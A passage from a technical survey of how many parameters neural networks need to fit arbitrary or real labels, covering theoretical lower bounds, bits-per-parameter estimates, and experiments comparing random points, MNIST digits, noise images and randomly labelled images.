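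Only a deep network can fit arbitrary labels with about √P parameters. A network with D layers and N parameters has a VC dimension of at most order N·D·log N, so it needs at least order P/(D·log P) parameters to fit arbitrary labels on P examples. A five-layer network therefore needs far more than √P parameters when P is large. Vardi and colleagues also give a construction for limited depth that uses about P/D parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

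The counting behind this bound also applies to random labels. A network of fixed depth with far fewer than P/log P parameters can produce only a tiny share of the 2^P labellings of P given points, so a labelling chosen by coin flips is almost certainly not among them. In networks of fixed depth, N* for random data therefore has to grow at least about as fast as P/log P, however good the training. The stability argument for trained networks could not give this lower limit.

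The minimum distance δ between points matters too. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with any common activation function needs at least (P−1)/2 parameters to fit every labelling of every set of P distinct points. Packing avoids this bound only because it excludes points that are too close together. Closer points need longer addresses, and the number of digits grows as log(1/δ).

Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, determined how close is too close. If the points may be as little as e^(−cP) apart, for a certain constant c, a ReLU network that can handle all such sets needs at least P/6 parameters. His proof uses points on a line:

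1. Lay out a fine grid of T positions, select P/2 pairs of adjacent positions, and give the two points in each pair opposite labels. The network's output then has to change sign within every selected pair.
2. On a line, the output of a ReLU network can change sign only a limited number of times. The limit is three times the product of the doubled layer widths. A single setting of the weights can therefore serve only a limited number of the possible selections of pairs.
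3. If T is exponentially large in P, there are so many possible selections that the network needs a huge number of different sign patterns on the grid. With fewer than P/6 parameters it cannot produce enough of them.

For the cases in between, Yang and Yang show that the parameter count must be at least of order log(1/δ), until this reaches P. For example, if the spacing δ shrinks as e^(−P^0.75), the network needs at least on the order of P^0.75 parameters.

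The random points in the 2018 experiments are much farther apart than that. Among P random points on a sphere, the smallest distance typically shrinks only as a power of P, so the √P construction applies to them. Their spacing therefore can't explain why the trained networks needed a number of parameters proportional to P.

Fitting P points with fewer than P parameters also requires a finite set of classes. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval and the network has to match them exactly, it needs at least P parameters, however far apart the points are. Yang and Yang explain this by dimension. The possible lists of labels fill a P-dimensional cube, but varying N parameters can produce a set of at most N dimensions. Packing several labels into one parameter can't help, because a real number has infinitely many digits.

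### Width, depth and convolution

Yang and Yang's main result describes how the shape of the network affects its size. Let m be the width and D the depth. With spacing that shrinks no faster than a power of P, and up to logarithmic factors, their network fits any labelling when m·D is about √P. It needs about √P neurons in total, whether it is wide or deep. Its parameter count is about m²·D, or m times √P, so narrower networks need fewer parameters. For a million samples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

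- 1,000 neurons wide and one layer deep: 1,000,000 parameters
- 100 neurons wide and 10 layers deep: 100,000 parameters
- 10 neurons wide and 100 layers deep: 10,000 parameters

The theorem of Yun and colleagues corresponds to the wide end of this range, and the theorem of Vardi and colleagues corresponds to the narrow end. The wider networks read several addresses from the packed number in parallel, so they need more neurons per layer but fewer layers. Yang and Yang also prove lower bounds for the product m·D. These bounds match their construction when the number of classes grows as a power of P and differ from it by a logarithmic factor when there are two classes.

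All these theorems are about fully connected networks. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, study convolutional networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts. Such a network can't fit arbitrary labels in the usual sense, because it has to give an image and its shifted copies the same class. The relevant sample count is therefore the number of images that are not shifted copies of one another. A 28-by-28 image can be shifted to 784 positions, counting the original, if pixels that leave on one side return on the other. If 10,000 images include no shifted copies of one another, adding every shifted copy gives 7.84 million samples, but this network can fit them no less easily than the original 10,000.

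Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen prove an upper bound on the size of a network of this kind that fits a given dataset. The bound depends on how the two classes are arranged in space and does not depend directly on the number of samples.

### Counting the bits

The linear and square-root results fit together once we count information. A coin flip carries one bit, so P random labels carry P bits, and the network has to hold all of them in its parameters. Suppose each of the N parameters can take 2^b different values, which means it has b bits. The network then has at most 2^(bN) different settings. Each setting gives one labelling of the P points, so producing all 2^P labellings requires bN ≥ P, or

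N ≥ P/b

By the same count, the chance that a network can fit a single random labelling is at most 2^(bN−P). A network with 1,800 parameters of 32 bits each can hold 57,600 bits, so the chance that it can fit 60,000 labels chosen by coin flip is at most 2^(−2,400).

For 60,000 coin-flip labels, the minimum is:

| Usable bits per parameter | Minimum number of parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 |
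| 16 | 3,750 |
| 32 | 1,875 |
| 245 | 245 |

A network with √P parameters therefore needs at least √P bits per weight, or 245 here. Ordinary computer arithmetic uses 16 or 32. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with P^(1−ε) parameters needs about P^ε bits per weight, for any ε between 0 and ½, and they give a construction that achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Using more than about √P bits per weight doesn't reduce the number of parameters further, because of the VC bound.

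If the number of usable bits per parameter, b, stays fixed as P grows, the bound P/b grows in proportion to P. We would therefore expect the linear growth seen in the experiments if training stores a roughly constant amount of information in each parameter.

Measurements support this. The networks in the 2018 experiments fitted 2.8 to 2.9 coin-flip labels per parameter, so each parameter held just under 3 bits. By the same measure, a linear classifier at Cover's capacity holds 2 bits per weight. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) found about 5 bits per parameter in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits in GPT-style language models trained on random sequences. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit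 weights raised that figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

These figures come from different architectures, tasks and methods. The 2018 experiments required every label to be right, while Morris and colleagues measured how much information a model had stored even when it could not reproduce all of its data. Even so, the results all lie between 2 and 5 bits per parameter, far below the 16 or 32 available.

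### Existence proofs and training

The constructions of Baum, Yun, Park, Vardi and Yang, and the one with 2P + d parameters, are existence proofs. Each sets the weights using all the samples and their labels. None shows that gradient descent would find such weights, although the lower bounds do apply to training.

The gap between the number of neurons that could suffice and the number used in training can be large even at moderate sizes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and about 1.2 million parameters reached 99.34 per cent accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with random labels. According to Vardi and colleagues, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues proved in 2020 that 4·⌈P/d⌉ hidden ReLU neurons can fit any real-valued labels of P points in general position, where d is the number of input values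 per point. These images have 2,352 input values each, so 88 neurons would be enough if the images meet that condition. The trained network had almost six times as many and still missed a few hundred labels, though nobody had tuned the training for random labels.

Some results go beyond proving that fitting weights exist, though they don't cover ordinary training. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel give a randomized algorithm that computes the weights of a fitting network in polynomial time with high probability, and the 2026 paper does the same for convolutional networks. *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterization via gradient descent on neural networks* (Daniely, 2020) proves that gradient descent can fit randomly labelled Gaussian points using a network with one hidden layer and a number of parameters proportional to P, up to logarithmic factors.

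No comparable theorem exists for networks with far fewer than P parameters. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can reach such a solution, and it seems unlikely to find their own construction. Reading the hundredth binary digit of a packed number takes 100 doublings, which magnify any change in that number by a factor of about 10^30. A gradient step of ordinary size would therefore scramble every label in the group. A 32-bit weight also has only 24 significant binary digits, so it could not hold the number.

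## Handwritten digits: a smaller critical size that grows more slowly

Handwritten digits take far fewer parameters to fit than random points. A network with about 3,900 parameters should fit roughly 11,000 random points, but it fitted at least 31,000 digits. The difference also seems to grow with the number of samples, P. However, MNIST is too small to show whether N* for digits eventually grows in proportion to P, keeps growing more slowly, or stops growing.

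### How the group measured the curve

Spigler and colleagues narrowed networks with one, three and five hidden layers, training them on 100 to 50,000 digit images. The inputs were ten principal components of the images, and the labels marked each digit as even or odd. The runs used the same hinge-loss procedure and failure criterion as for random points, with at most 2 million steps per run.

Sorting digits by parity is not especially easy, because each class contains five different digits. The network has to put a 4 in the same class as a 0 and in a different class from a 9, even though a 4 often looks more like a 9. Dividing the ten digits into two classes differently might have given a different curve.

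Stopping training too early is unlikely to explain the slow growth. It leads to overestimates of N*, and for random points this error increased with P. If the same holds for digits, stopping early would make N* appear to grow faster with P.

As with random data, Geiger and colleagues found essentially the same N* for all three depths, especially at larger P. At small P, N* can be measured only coarsely in deep networks, because there are hardly any widths to choose from. With five hidden layers and ten inputs, a network two neurons wide has 39 parameters after subtracting the redundant ones, and the next size up has 70. A hundred random points need only about 35.

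### What compressing the images may have changed

The group reduced the images to ten numbers partly because it wanted to compute the Hessian near the transition. For the network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, this N × N matrix has about 15 million entries. With all 784 pixels as inputs, the same network would have about 27,000 parameters and a Hessian with more than 700 million entries.

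Full images would also have made N* hard to measure because, as Geiger and colleagues note in their 2020 review, the critical width would be only a few neurons. For example, with five hidden layers and 784 inputs, a network four neurons wide has about 3,200 parameters, and one five neurons wide has about 4,000. N* could be measured only in steps of about 800 parameters, and the network would have to represent every image with four or five numbers.

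The compression could have moved the curve in either direction. It removes most of the first-layer weights, which lowers the parameter count at a given width. But it discards information that helps distinguish even digits from odd ones, which should make the labels harder to fit.

The group judged this loss to be small, but their later results suggest it was noticeable. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10,000 digits. They estimated that the test error of very wide networks levels off at about 5.4 per cent with ten components. With 30 components, they estimated an error of about 2.1 per cent for the average of many networks with 16,000 parameters each. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but both largely remove the noise from random starting weights. Some digits that are easy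 to tell apart in 30 dimensions are therefore probably very close together in ten, which may raise N*.

### One network on both kinds of data

The clearest comparison uses the network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, which has about 3,900 parameters. At 2.8 to 2.9 samples per parameter, it should fit about 11,000 random points. Spigler and colleagues trained it for 3 million steps on between 31,000 and 68,000 digits. To get enough images, they included those that MNIST normally reserves for testing. The number of unsatisfied images jumped from zero to a large value within this range, so the network's limit lies between 31,000 and 68,000 digits.

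| | Random points | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that 3,900 parameters can fit | about 11,000 | between 31,000 and 68,000 |
| Samples per parameter | 2.8 to 2.9 | between 8 and 17 |
| Parameters per sample | about 0.35 | between 0.06 and 0.13 |
| Unsatisfied samples per parameter at the jump | 0.7 to 0.75 | about 0.5 |
| Unsatisfied share of all samples at the jump | about 26% | between 3% and 6% |

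The random-data figures are scaled down in proportion from networks with about 8,000 parameters. To fit as many random points as this network fitted digits, a network would need 11,000 to 24,000 parameters, roughly three to six times as many as this one has.

This single point on the digit curve shows that N* is smaller for digits, but not how fast it grows. The evidence for slower growth comes from the narrowing runs at different sample counts, where Geiger and colleagues found that N* was significantly smaller than for random data and that the difference seemed to increase with P. Neither of the two 2019 papers on the jamming transition reports an exponent for this growth.

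### Fewer unsatisfied samples at the transition

The transition on digits looks the same as on random points in most respects, including the sudden jump in unsatisfied samples and the shape of the Hessian.

The size of the jump differs between digits and random data. When the network is slightly too small to fit the digits, training gets stuck with about 0.5 unsatisfied samples per parameter, or about 1,950 images for the network with 3,900 parameters. Only 3 to 6 per cent of the digits fail to clear the margin. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the number of unsatisfied samples per parameter is not universal.

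This helps explain why the stability argument gives such a loose bound for digits. About half of the eigenvalues of H_p, the part of the Hessian that can curve downwards, were again negative, and the number of kinks was about 0.19N. The network therefore needs at least 0.5N − 0.19N = 0.31N unsatisfied samples to get stuck, which gives N* ≤ P/0.31, or about 3.2P.

The measured critical size is 25 to 55 times smaller than this limit, mostly because the limit allows for every sample being unsatisfied. That allowance accounts for a factor of 16 to 35 on digits, compared with 3.8 on random points.

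If a network always gets stuck with about 0.5 unsatisfied samples per parameter, the critical size N* is about twice the number of samples unsatisfied at the transition. N* would then grow more slowly than P whenever these difficult samples become a smaller share of the data as P increases. However, the 0.5 comes from a single network size, so this relation is untested at other values of P.

### Three ways the curve could continue

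Geiger and colleagues leave open what happens to N* as P goes to infinity, a limit they call hypothetical. For digits, N* could eventually grow linearly with P, as it does for random data, but with a smaller slope. They also allow that N* could keep growing more slowly than linearly or approach a finite value.

If the critical size has a finite limit, a network larger than that limit could fit any number of digits. This is possible in principle. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (Franz, Hwang and Urbani, 2018) points out that a network can learn an unlimited number of examples if the task is simple enough for its architecture, just as a straight line can fit a million points that lie on it.

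The gap between the two curves widens in all three cases. If both curves are straight lines, with random data needing 0.35 parameters per sample and digits needing 0.05, the difference still grows from 300 parameters at 1,000 samples to 15,000 at 50,000. To tell the cases apart, we need to look at the shape of the digit curve.

The following three curves are invented for illustration. All of them pass through 3,900 parameters at 50,000 samples, which is consistent with the measured range, and through the same arbitrary value at 10,000 samples:

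- **Linear:** N* = 1,205 + 0.0539·P
- **Square root:** N* = 17.44·√P
- **Ceiling:** N* = 5,644·P/(P + 22,361)

| Samples P | Linear | Square root | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,740 | 1,740 | 1,740 |
| 20,000 | 2,280 | 2,470 | 2,660 |
| 30,000 | 2,820 | 3,020 | 3,230 |
| 50,000 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 70,000 | 4,980 | 4,610 | 4,280 |
| 1,000,000 | 55,100 | 17,400 | 5,520 |

At a million samples, the linear curve is ten times as high as the one with a ceiling, but up to 70,000, which is all of MNIST, neighbouring curves differ by at most about 8 per cent. With five hidden layers, N* can only be measured to about that precision, because going from 23 to 24 neurons per layer raises the parameter count from 2,370 to 2,569. Networks with one hidden layer can be sized in steps of 11 parameters. But N* also varies with the starting weights and the length of training, so finer steps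 alone might not be enough to distinguish the curves.

The difference is clearer on logarithmic axes, where a law of the form N* = c·P^s is a straight line with slope s, and proportional growth has a slope of 1. Between 10,000 and 50,000 samples, the slope of the linear curve above rises from 0.31 to 0.69 because its constant term matters less and less. The slope of the square-root curve stays at 0.5, and that of the curve with a ceiling falls from 0.69 to 0.31. All three have the same average slope over this range, so telling them apart requires measuring how the slope changes, which takes more precision than measuring the slope itself.

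A ceiling could also appear only at much larger sample counts. In a numerical test of Dirksen and colleagues' randomized algorithm for computing weights that fit the data, the required width of the first layer increased up to about 800,000 samples and then stayed constant. An experiment that stopped at 70,000 would have shown only the increase. The algorithm is very different from gradient descent, so the 800,000 figure gives no indication of where the critical size might level off for networks trained on digits.

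### How the wording became firmer

Later descriptions of this result are more definite than the first. Geiger and colleagues call sub-linear growth and a finite limit "possible alternatives" to the linear law. When presenting the data, Spigler and colleagues also write that N* could grow sub-linearly or tend to a finite value, but in their conclusions they write that it "appears to scale sub-linearly with P". The 2020 review describes the dependence without qualification as linear for random data and sub-linear for structured data.

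The review illustrates this with a chart showing which networks with three hidden layers reached zero loss on MNIST. The chart comes from the group's earlier work, so the review's firmer wording isn't based on a wider range of P. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also interprets the same experiments as showing sub-linear growth.

Both wordings are defensible if they refer to different things. "Sub-linear" fits the measured range, where N* reportedly grew more slowly than for random data, but the evidence doesn't show that growth is sub-linear as P goes to infinity. The linear curve in the table above would also look sub-linear up to 70,000 samples, because N* increases by a factor of only about 2.2 when P increases fivefold.

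### Later measurements on images

The same group later located the transition in several other experiments, but each used a single sample count. In *Scaling description of generalization*, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000 digits, again with ten components and parity labels. They also used a second method to locate N*, based on the size of the network's outputs rather than the first width that fails. A network that is barely large enough needs very large outputs to get every sample past the margin. The group argued that the typical output size should grow as 1/(N − N*) as N decreases towards N*, and they adjusted N* until the measurements followed this law. Longer training brought the measurements closer to the law, so the method is useful for estimating where the threshold would be if training could run forever.

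The group also found a threshold in a more realistic architecture, convolutional networks trained on colour photographs. The networks had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the group trained them on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with all ten classes and no compression. They varied the number of channels (filters in each convolutional layer) from 2 to 2,048, with 20 random starts for each value. The transition occurred between 24 and 28 channels. They used only one training-set size, so the experiment can't show how the threshold grows with the number of images.

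The threshold measurements in the 2020 review also kept P fixed, at 5,000 digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The group reduced each photograph to 30 components and sorted the photographs into two classes.

Another paper, *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021), comes close to measuring a curve. It used between 1,000 and 5,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each sample count, it chose roughly the smallest round number of hidden neurons that met a condition in its theory about over-parametrized networks. The purpose was to test that theory, and the condition is not the same as reaching zero loss under the 2018 procedure. The range of P is also much narrower than in the original experiments.

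As of late 2026, it appears that no other group has published a replication of the N*(P) curve for digits, and that no one has published an extension of it to a larger set of images using the same method. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues have since measured the same boundary by fixing the size of the network and finding how many images it can fit. The evidence that N* itself grows more slowly for images therefore still comes from one group, one dataset of 70,000 digits and one way of compressing them.

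## Separating the effect of the images from the effect of the labels

Handwritten digits took fewer parameters to fit than random points, but the two datasets differ in both their inputs and their labels. Later experimenters changed only one of these at a time. When they kept the images and randomized the labels, networks fitted fewer samples or took longer to fit them. Replacing randomly labelled images with noise makes no difference for linear classifiers, and the results for other networks conflict. Real data therefore seems to need fewer parameters mainly because its labels follow a rule the network can learn.

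### The four combinations of inputs and labels

Inputs can be real or random, and labels can follow a rule or be random, which gives four combinations:

- Real images with their true labels are the ordinary case and serve as the baseline.
- Real images with random labels show what images cost when there is no rule to learn. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* made this test well known. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) and *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) also include it, and so do the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.
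- Random inputs with random labels include the random points of the 2018 experiments and the noise images that all of these papers except the one by Li and colleagues used. Noise images belong here even if they keep the original labels, because the noise has no relation to them.
- Random inputs with labels that follow a rule are rare in this literature. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses Gaussian inputs that get some of their labels from a fixed "teacher" function and the rest by chance. Its calculations cover models trained with a convex loss, such as a linear classifier on fixed random features, so they do not show what happens in a network that trains all its layers.

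### Measuring how many samples a fixed network fits

The largest study of these combinations measured effective model complexity (EMC). *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defined it as the largest P at which the average training error is at most a tolerance ε. The researchers set ε to 0.1, which allows one sample in ten to be wrong, and say they have no principled way to choose it. They also note that longer training raises the EMC.

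Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues require every sample to be right, though accepting 98 per cent did not change their results significantly. A network can also fail because training stopped too soon, so they check that each run has ended at a minimum of the loss:

1. The gradient must be smaller than a threshold. They set this threshold by hand for each type of network, after looking at runs with few samples.
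2. The average loss must not have fallen for ten epochs in a row. An epoch is one pass through the training set.
3. The Hessian must have no eigenvalue below −0.01, so that the loss does not curve noticeably downwards in any direction.

If a network with 100,000 parameters has an EMC of 50,000, then N* at 50,000 samples is about 100,000. An EMC below the number of parameters therefore means that the network needs more than one parameter per sample.

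Standard image collections are too small to measure large networks this way. The group therefore used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make 20 million pictures in ten classes, each 128 by 128 pixels. This dataset, ImageNet-20MS, avoids MNIST's limit of 70,000 samples. However, the generated pictures may be more regular than photographs.

### True labels, random labels and noise

The group trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks of various widths on four versions of this dataset: one with the true labels, one with random labels, one with Gaussian noise in place of the images, and one with the pixels of every image in the same scrambled order.

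| Version of the data | Samples fitted by fully connected networks | Samples fitted by convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images with true labels | Fewer than they have parameters | More than they have parameters |
| Images with random labels | Fewer than with true labels | Fewer than with true labels |
| Noise instead of images | More than with true labels | More than with random labels, but far fewer than with true labels |
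| Scrambled pixels | As many as in the original order | Fewer than in the original order |

Comparing true and random labels on the same images isolates the effect of the labels. Both types of network could fit fewer samples when the labels were random, with no rule linking them to the images.

Comparing randomly labelled images with noise isolates the effect of the inputs. In this comparison, the structure of the images made fitting harder. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that noise is easier to separate because its points lie far apart in high dimensions. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers. If these are independent Gaussian noise, the distances between pairs of pictures typically vary by only about 0.3 per cent. Real pictures of similar scenes can be much closer together than average, and when two of them have different random labels, the network's output has to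 change over a short distance.

Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way removes no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so reordering its first-layer weights to match undoes the scrambling. A convolutional network detects patterns in small patches, and scrambling destroys those patterns. How many fewer parameters a network needs to fit true labels than random ones therefore depends on whether its architecture suits the rule relating images to labels.

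Convolutional networks also fitted more samples than fully connected networks and vision transformers of the same size, and the ranking was the same on randomized data. They must therefore have some advantage besides generalizing better from images. There is little theory to explain this advantage. Dirksen and colleagues know of only one earlier theorem on the memorization capacity of convolutional networks, by Nguyen and Hein.

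Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and label smoothing, which trains the network to give less certain answers, lowered the EMC of convolutional networks. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly, improved generalization but did not lower the EMC, even with random labels.

### Number of classes and image size

To test how the number of classes affects fitting, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones and kept all the images. As the number of classes rose, convolutional networks fitted fewer samples with true labels but more with random labels. The group's explanation is that random labels force a network to put dissimilar images in the same class, which happens less often when there are more classes.

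The result for random labels is surprising because a random label carries one bit of information with two classes, 3.3 bits with ten and 6.6 bits with 100. If these networks were close to a fixed limit on bits per parameter, more classes should have made random labels harder to fit.

The number of classes doesn't explain all the differences between datasets. When the group turned several datasets into two-class problems, networks could fit more samples from the image datasets, but still fewer than from tabular data such as census records. Among the image datasets with their original classes, the EMC was highest for MNIST and lowest for ImageNet. This ranking matches how accurately networks classify new images from each dataset.

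The group also tested the effect of image size by resizing images to between 16 by 16 and 256 by 256 pixels. Their convolutional networks fitted a larger number of correctly labelled images at low resolution. Larger images add no parameters to these networks, because the networks average over all positions before the final layer.

### Capacity gained from true labels and generalization

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated the percentage by which each network's EMC rose when they replaced random labels with true ones. They compared this gain with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. The correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones, so networks that gained more capacity from true labels tended to have smaller gaps.

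Both quantities may depend on how well a network learns the rule. A network that has learned it classifies many more samples correctly without needing more parameters, whether or not they are in the training set. The optimizer results are consistent with this, since stochastic gradient descent fitted more samples than full-batch training only when the labels were true.

### Networks with parameters to spare

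The randomization tests in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* can't locate the critical size, because nearly all the networks were far above it. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters for 50,000 training images, or 24 to 35 parameters per image. A convolutional Inception network and a fully connected network with three hidden layers both fitted all the random labels. AlexNet, an older convolutional design, fitted 99.82 per cent of them. On ImageNet, with over a million images and random labels from 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the labels without retuning.

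These tests do show which data take longer to fit. Random labels slowed training by a small constant factor, and the more labels the experimenters randomized, the longer it took. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the loss started to fall sooner than with random labels on real images. The paper's tentative explanation, which Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues share, is that images of one category resemble each other, unlike noise images.

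Arpit and colleagues found signs that real data need less capacity. They trained fully connected networks of different sizes, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST and counted the epochs needed to fit every sample. Adding neurons shortened training up to a point, and that point came at a smaller network size with real digits than when noise replaced some of the images.

They also found that images share useful patterns even when their labels are random. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With noise inputs, the error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would predict. The rates varied more with real images and random labels, so some of those examples were consistently easier than others.

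### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues measured how many adjustable numbers a task requires without making the network smaller. They kept a large network and let its N parameters W move only within a random subspace:

W = W₀ + A·v

Here W₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix with N rows and k columns, and v is a list of k numbers. Training adjusts only v. The experimenters increased k until the network reached 90 per cent of the accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way, and called this value of k the intrinsic dimension.

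A toy problem with 1,000 parameters illustrates the idea. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, which makes ten conditions. Solutions can vary freely in the other 990 dimensions, so a random ten-dimensional subspace is enough to reach a solution.

On MNIST with true labels, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed a k of about 750. Across 20 networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, k varied by a factor of only 1.33.

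With shuffled labels, k was far larger. For these runs, Li and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers and 959,610 parameters. They measured accuracy on the training set because no network can predict the random labels of new images.

| Training images with shuffled labels | Numbers needed (k) | Numbers per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90,000 | 18.0 |
| 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 190,000 | 3.8 |

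With all 50,000 images, shuffling the labels raised k from about 750 to 190,000, a factor of about 250. This factor is only approximate because the figure for true labels is based on accuracy on new images. But both cases used the same digit images, so the increase comes from the labels.

Li and colleagues suggest that k grew more slowly than the number of random labels because the network reuses some shared machinery to store them. The results also nearly fit a simpler description, in which k is a fixed amount of about 80,000 plus a constant amount per label. Each additional label added 2 to k between 5,000 and 25,000 images, and 2.4 between 25,000 and 50,000. With only three sample counts, the experiment can't show that each additional random label needs fewer parameters as P grows. For true labels, Li and colleagues suggest that k might stop growing even for very large datasets, but they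 did not vary P to test this.

The method also shows which features of a convolutional network reduce the number of parameters it needs. LeNet, a small convolutional network, needed a k of only 290 on MNIST. It needed 600 when each position in the image had its own filters, 425 when the filters were shared but covered the whole image, and 2,000 when they were neither shared nor local. Scrambling the pixels raised LeNet's k to 1,400 but left the fully connected network's at 750. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later found the same pattern.

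### Linear classifiers with random labels

The structure of the images has almost no effect on whether a linear classifier can fit random labels. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) passed images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) through fixed transformations, assigned labels by coin flip and trained a linear classifier on the result. The curves of training loss against P/N for these images were indistinguishable from the curve for Gaussian noise.

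It was already clear that the thresholds, P = N for the square loss and Cover's P = 2N for the hinge loss, do not depend on the inputs. Gerace and colleagues show that the loss beyond the threshold does not depend on them either. For the square loss, it is ½(1 − N/P) for both images and noise, so it is ¼ when there are twice as many samples as weights.

The proofs cover very large datasets drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. For losses other than the square loss, the clouds must also satisfy a similarity condition. The inputs must have full rank, but raw images may not, because some pixels are always black. In that case, the rank replaces N in the thresholds. With regularization, the loss also depends on how strongly the inputs vary in each direction.

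The result extends to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, because such networks behave like linear models. It does not extend to networks that learn their own features, where Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found a difference between images and noise.

### Conflicting results on noise images

In the newest of these experiments, images made of random pixels were the hardest to fit. Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels, with random labels, or with the images replaced by random pixels. Each run ended when the network fitted every sample, or after 100 epochs. They did this once with a fixed batch size and step size, and once with both increasing in proportion to P.

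They report how fast the required width grows with P. Since the parameter count of these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, doubling their slopes gives an approximate exponent s in N* = c·P^s:

| Data | Fixed batch and step size | Batch and step size growing with P |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Random pixels | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.9 |

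With a fixed batch size, the critical size grew more slowly for true labels than for noise, as in the 2018 experiments. For random labels on real images, it grew almost in proportion to P. The exponents for random pixels were well above 1, probably because training was limited to 100 epochs. Short training runs in the 2018 experiments also made N* rise faster than P. Attri and Guth trained only one network for each setting and note that training on random pixels was sometimes unstable.

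Their results for a wide network are closer to the earlier findings. In a network four times the basic width, with a fixed batch size, they estimate that reaching 95 per cent accuracy on a very large dataset would take about 29 epochs for random pixels and 35 for random labels. Noise may therefore be quicker to fit when the network is wide but require more width when training time is short. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues set no fixed limit on epochs and checked that training had reached a minimum. They found that noise was easier to fit for convolutional networks too.

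### Why some networks fit less than one sample per parameter

In the 2018 experiments, networks fitted 2.8 to 2.9 random points per parameter. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' networks fitted less than one randomly labelled image per parameter, and their fully connected networks fitted less than one image per parameter even with true labels. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect these figures.

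One possible explanation is the number of classes. If a parameter can hold 2.85 bits, as in the 2018 experiments, it can hold 2.85 labels from two classes but only 0.86 labels from ten, which would be enough to bring the ratio below one. However, on CIFAR-100, random labels were easier to fit when there were more classes, contrary to this explanation. Counting capacity in bits also leaves a gap. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers trained on random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter, although their capacity also grew roughly in proportion to N.

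The input dimension, which sets the number of first-layer weights, is a more promising explanation for fully connected networks. At full resolution, each neuron in the first layer has 49,152 weights. These weights can change the neuron's values on P samples in at most P independent ways, so with 10,000 images at least 39,152 of them are redundant, but they still count towards N. Geiger and colleagues avoided this by compressing the digits to ten inputs. They found that the dimension of random points had little effect on N*, but they tested only dimensions much smaller than 49,152.

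First-layer weights don't explain the results for convolutional networks, because their filters have the same number of weights whatever the image size. These networks also fitted fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters.

The stopping rules differ too. Geiger and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and confirmed that this was long enough for the curve to converge. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues stopped once the loss had not improved for ten epochs and their other two checks had passed. Training slows near the threshold, so this second rule might end some runs that would eventually have succeeded. Neither group tried the other's rule on its own networks.

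Finally, the 2018 runs with the hinge loss used the ADAM optimizer, while Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent by default. Li and colleagues found it difficult to reach high training accuracy on shuffled MNIST labels with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but ADAM reliably fitted every label. In convolutional networks, however, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw no advantage for any particular optimizer on random labels. None of these studies measured how much each of the four differences contributes in fully connected networks trained on images.

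### Why noise was easier than correctly labelled images

In the 2018 experiments, a fully connected network fitted about three to six times as many digits as random points. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that fully connected networks fitted more noise images than correctly labelled real images.

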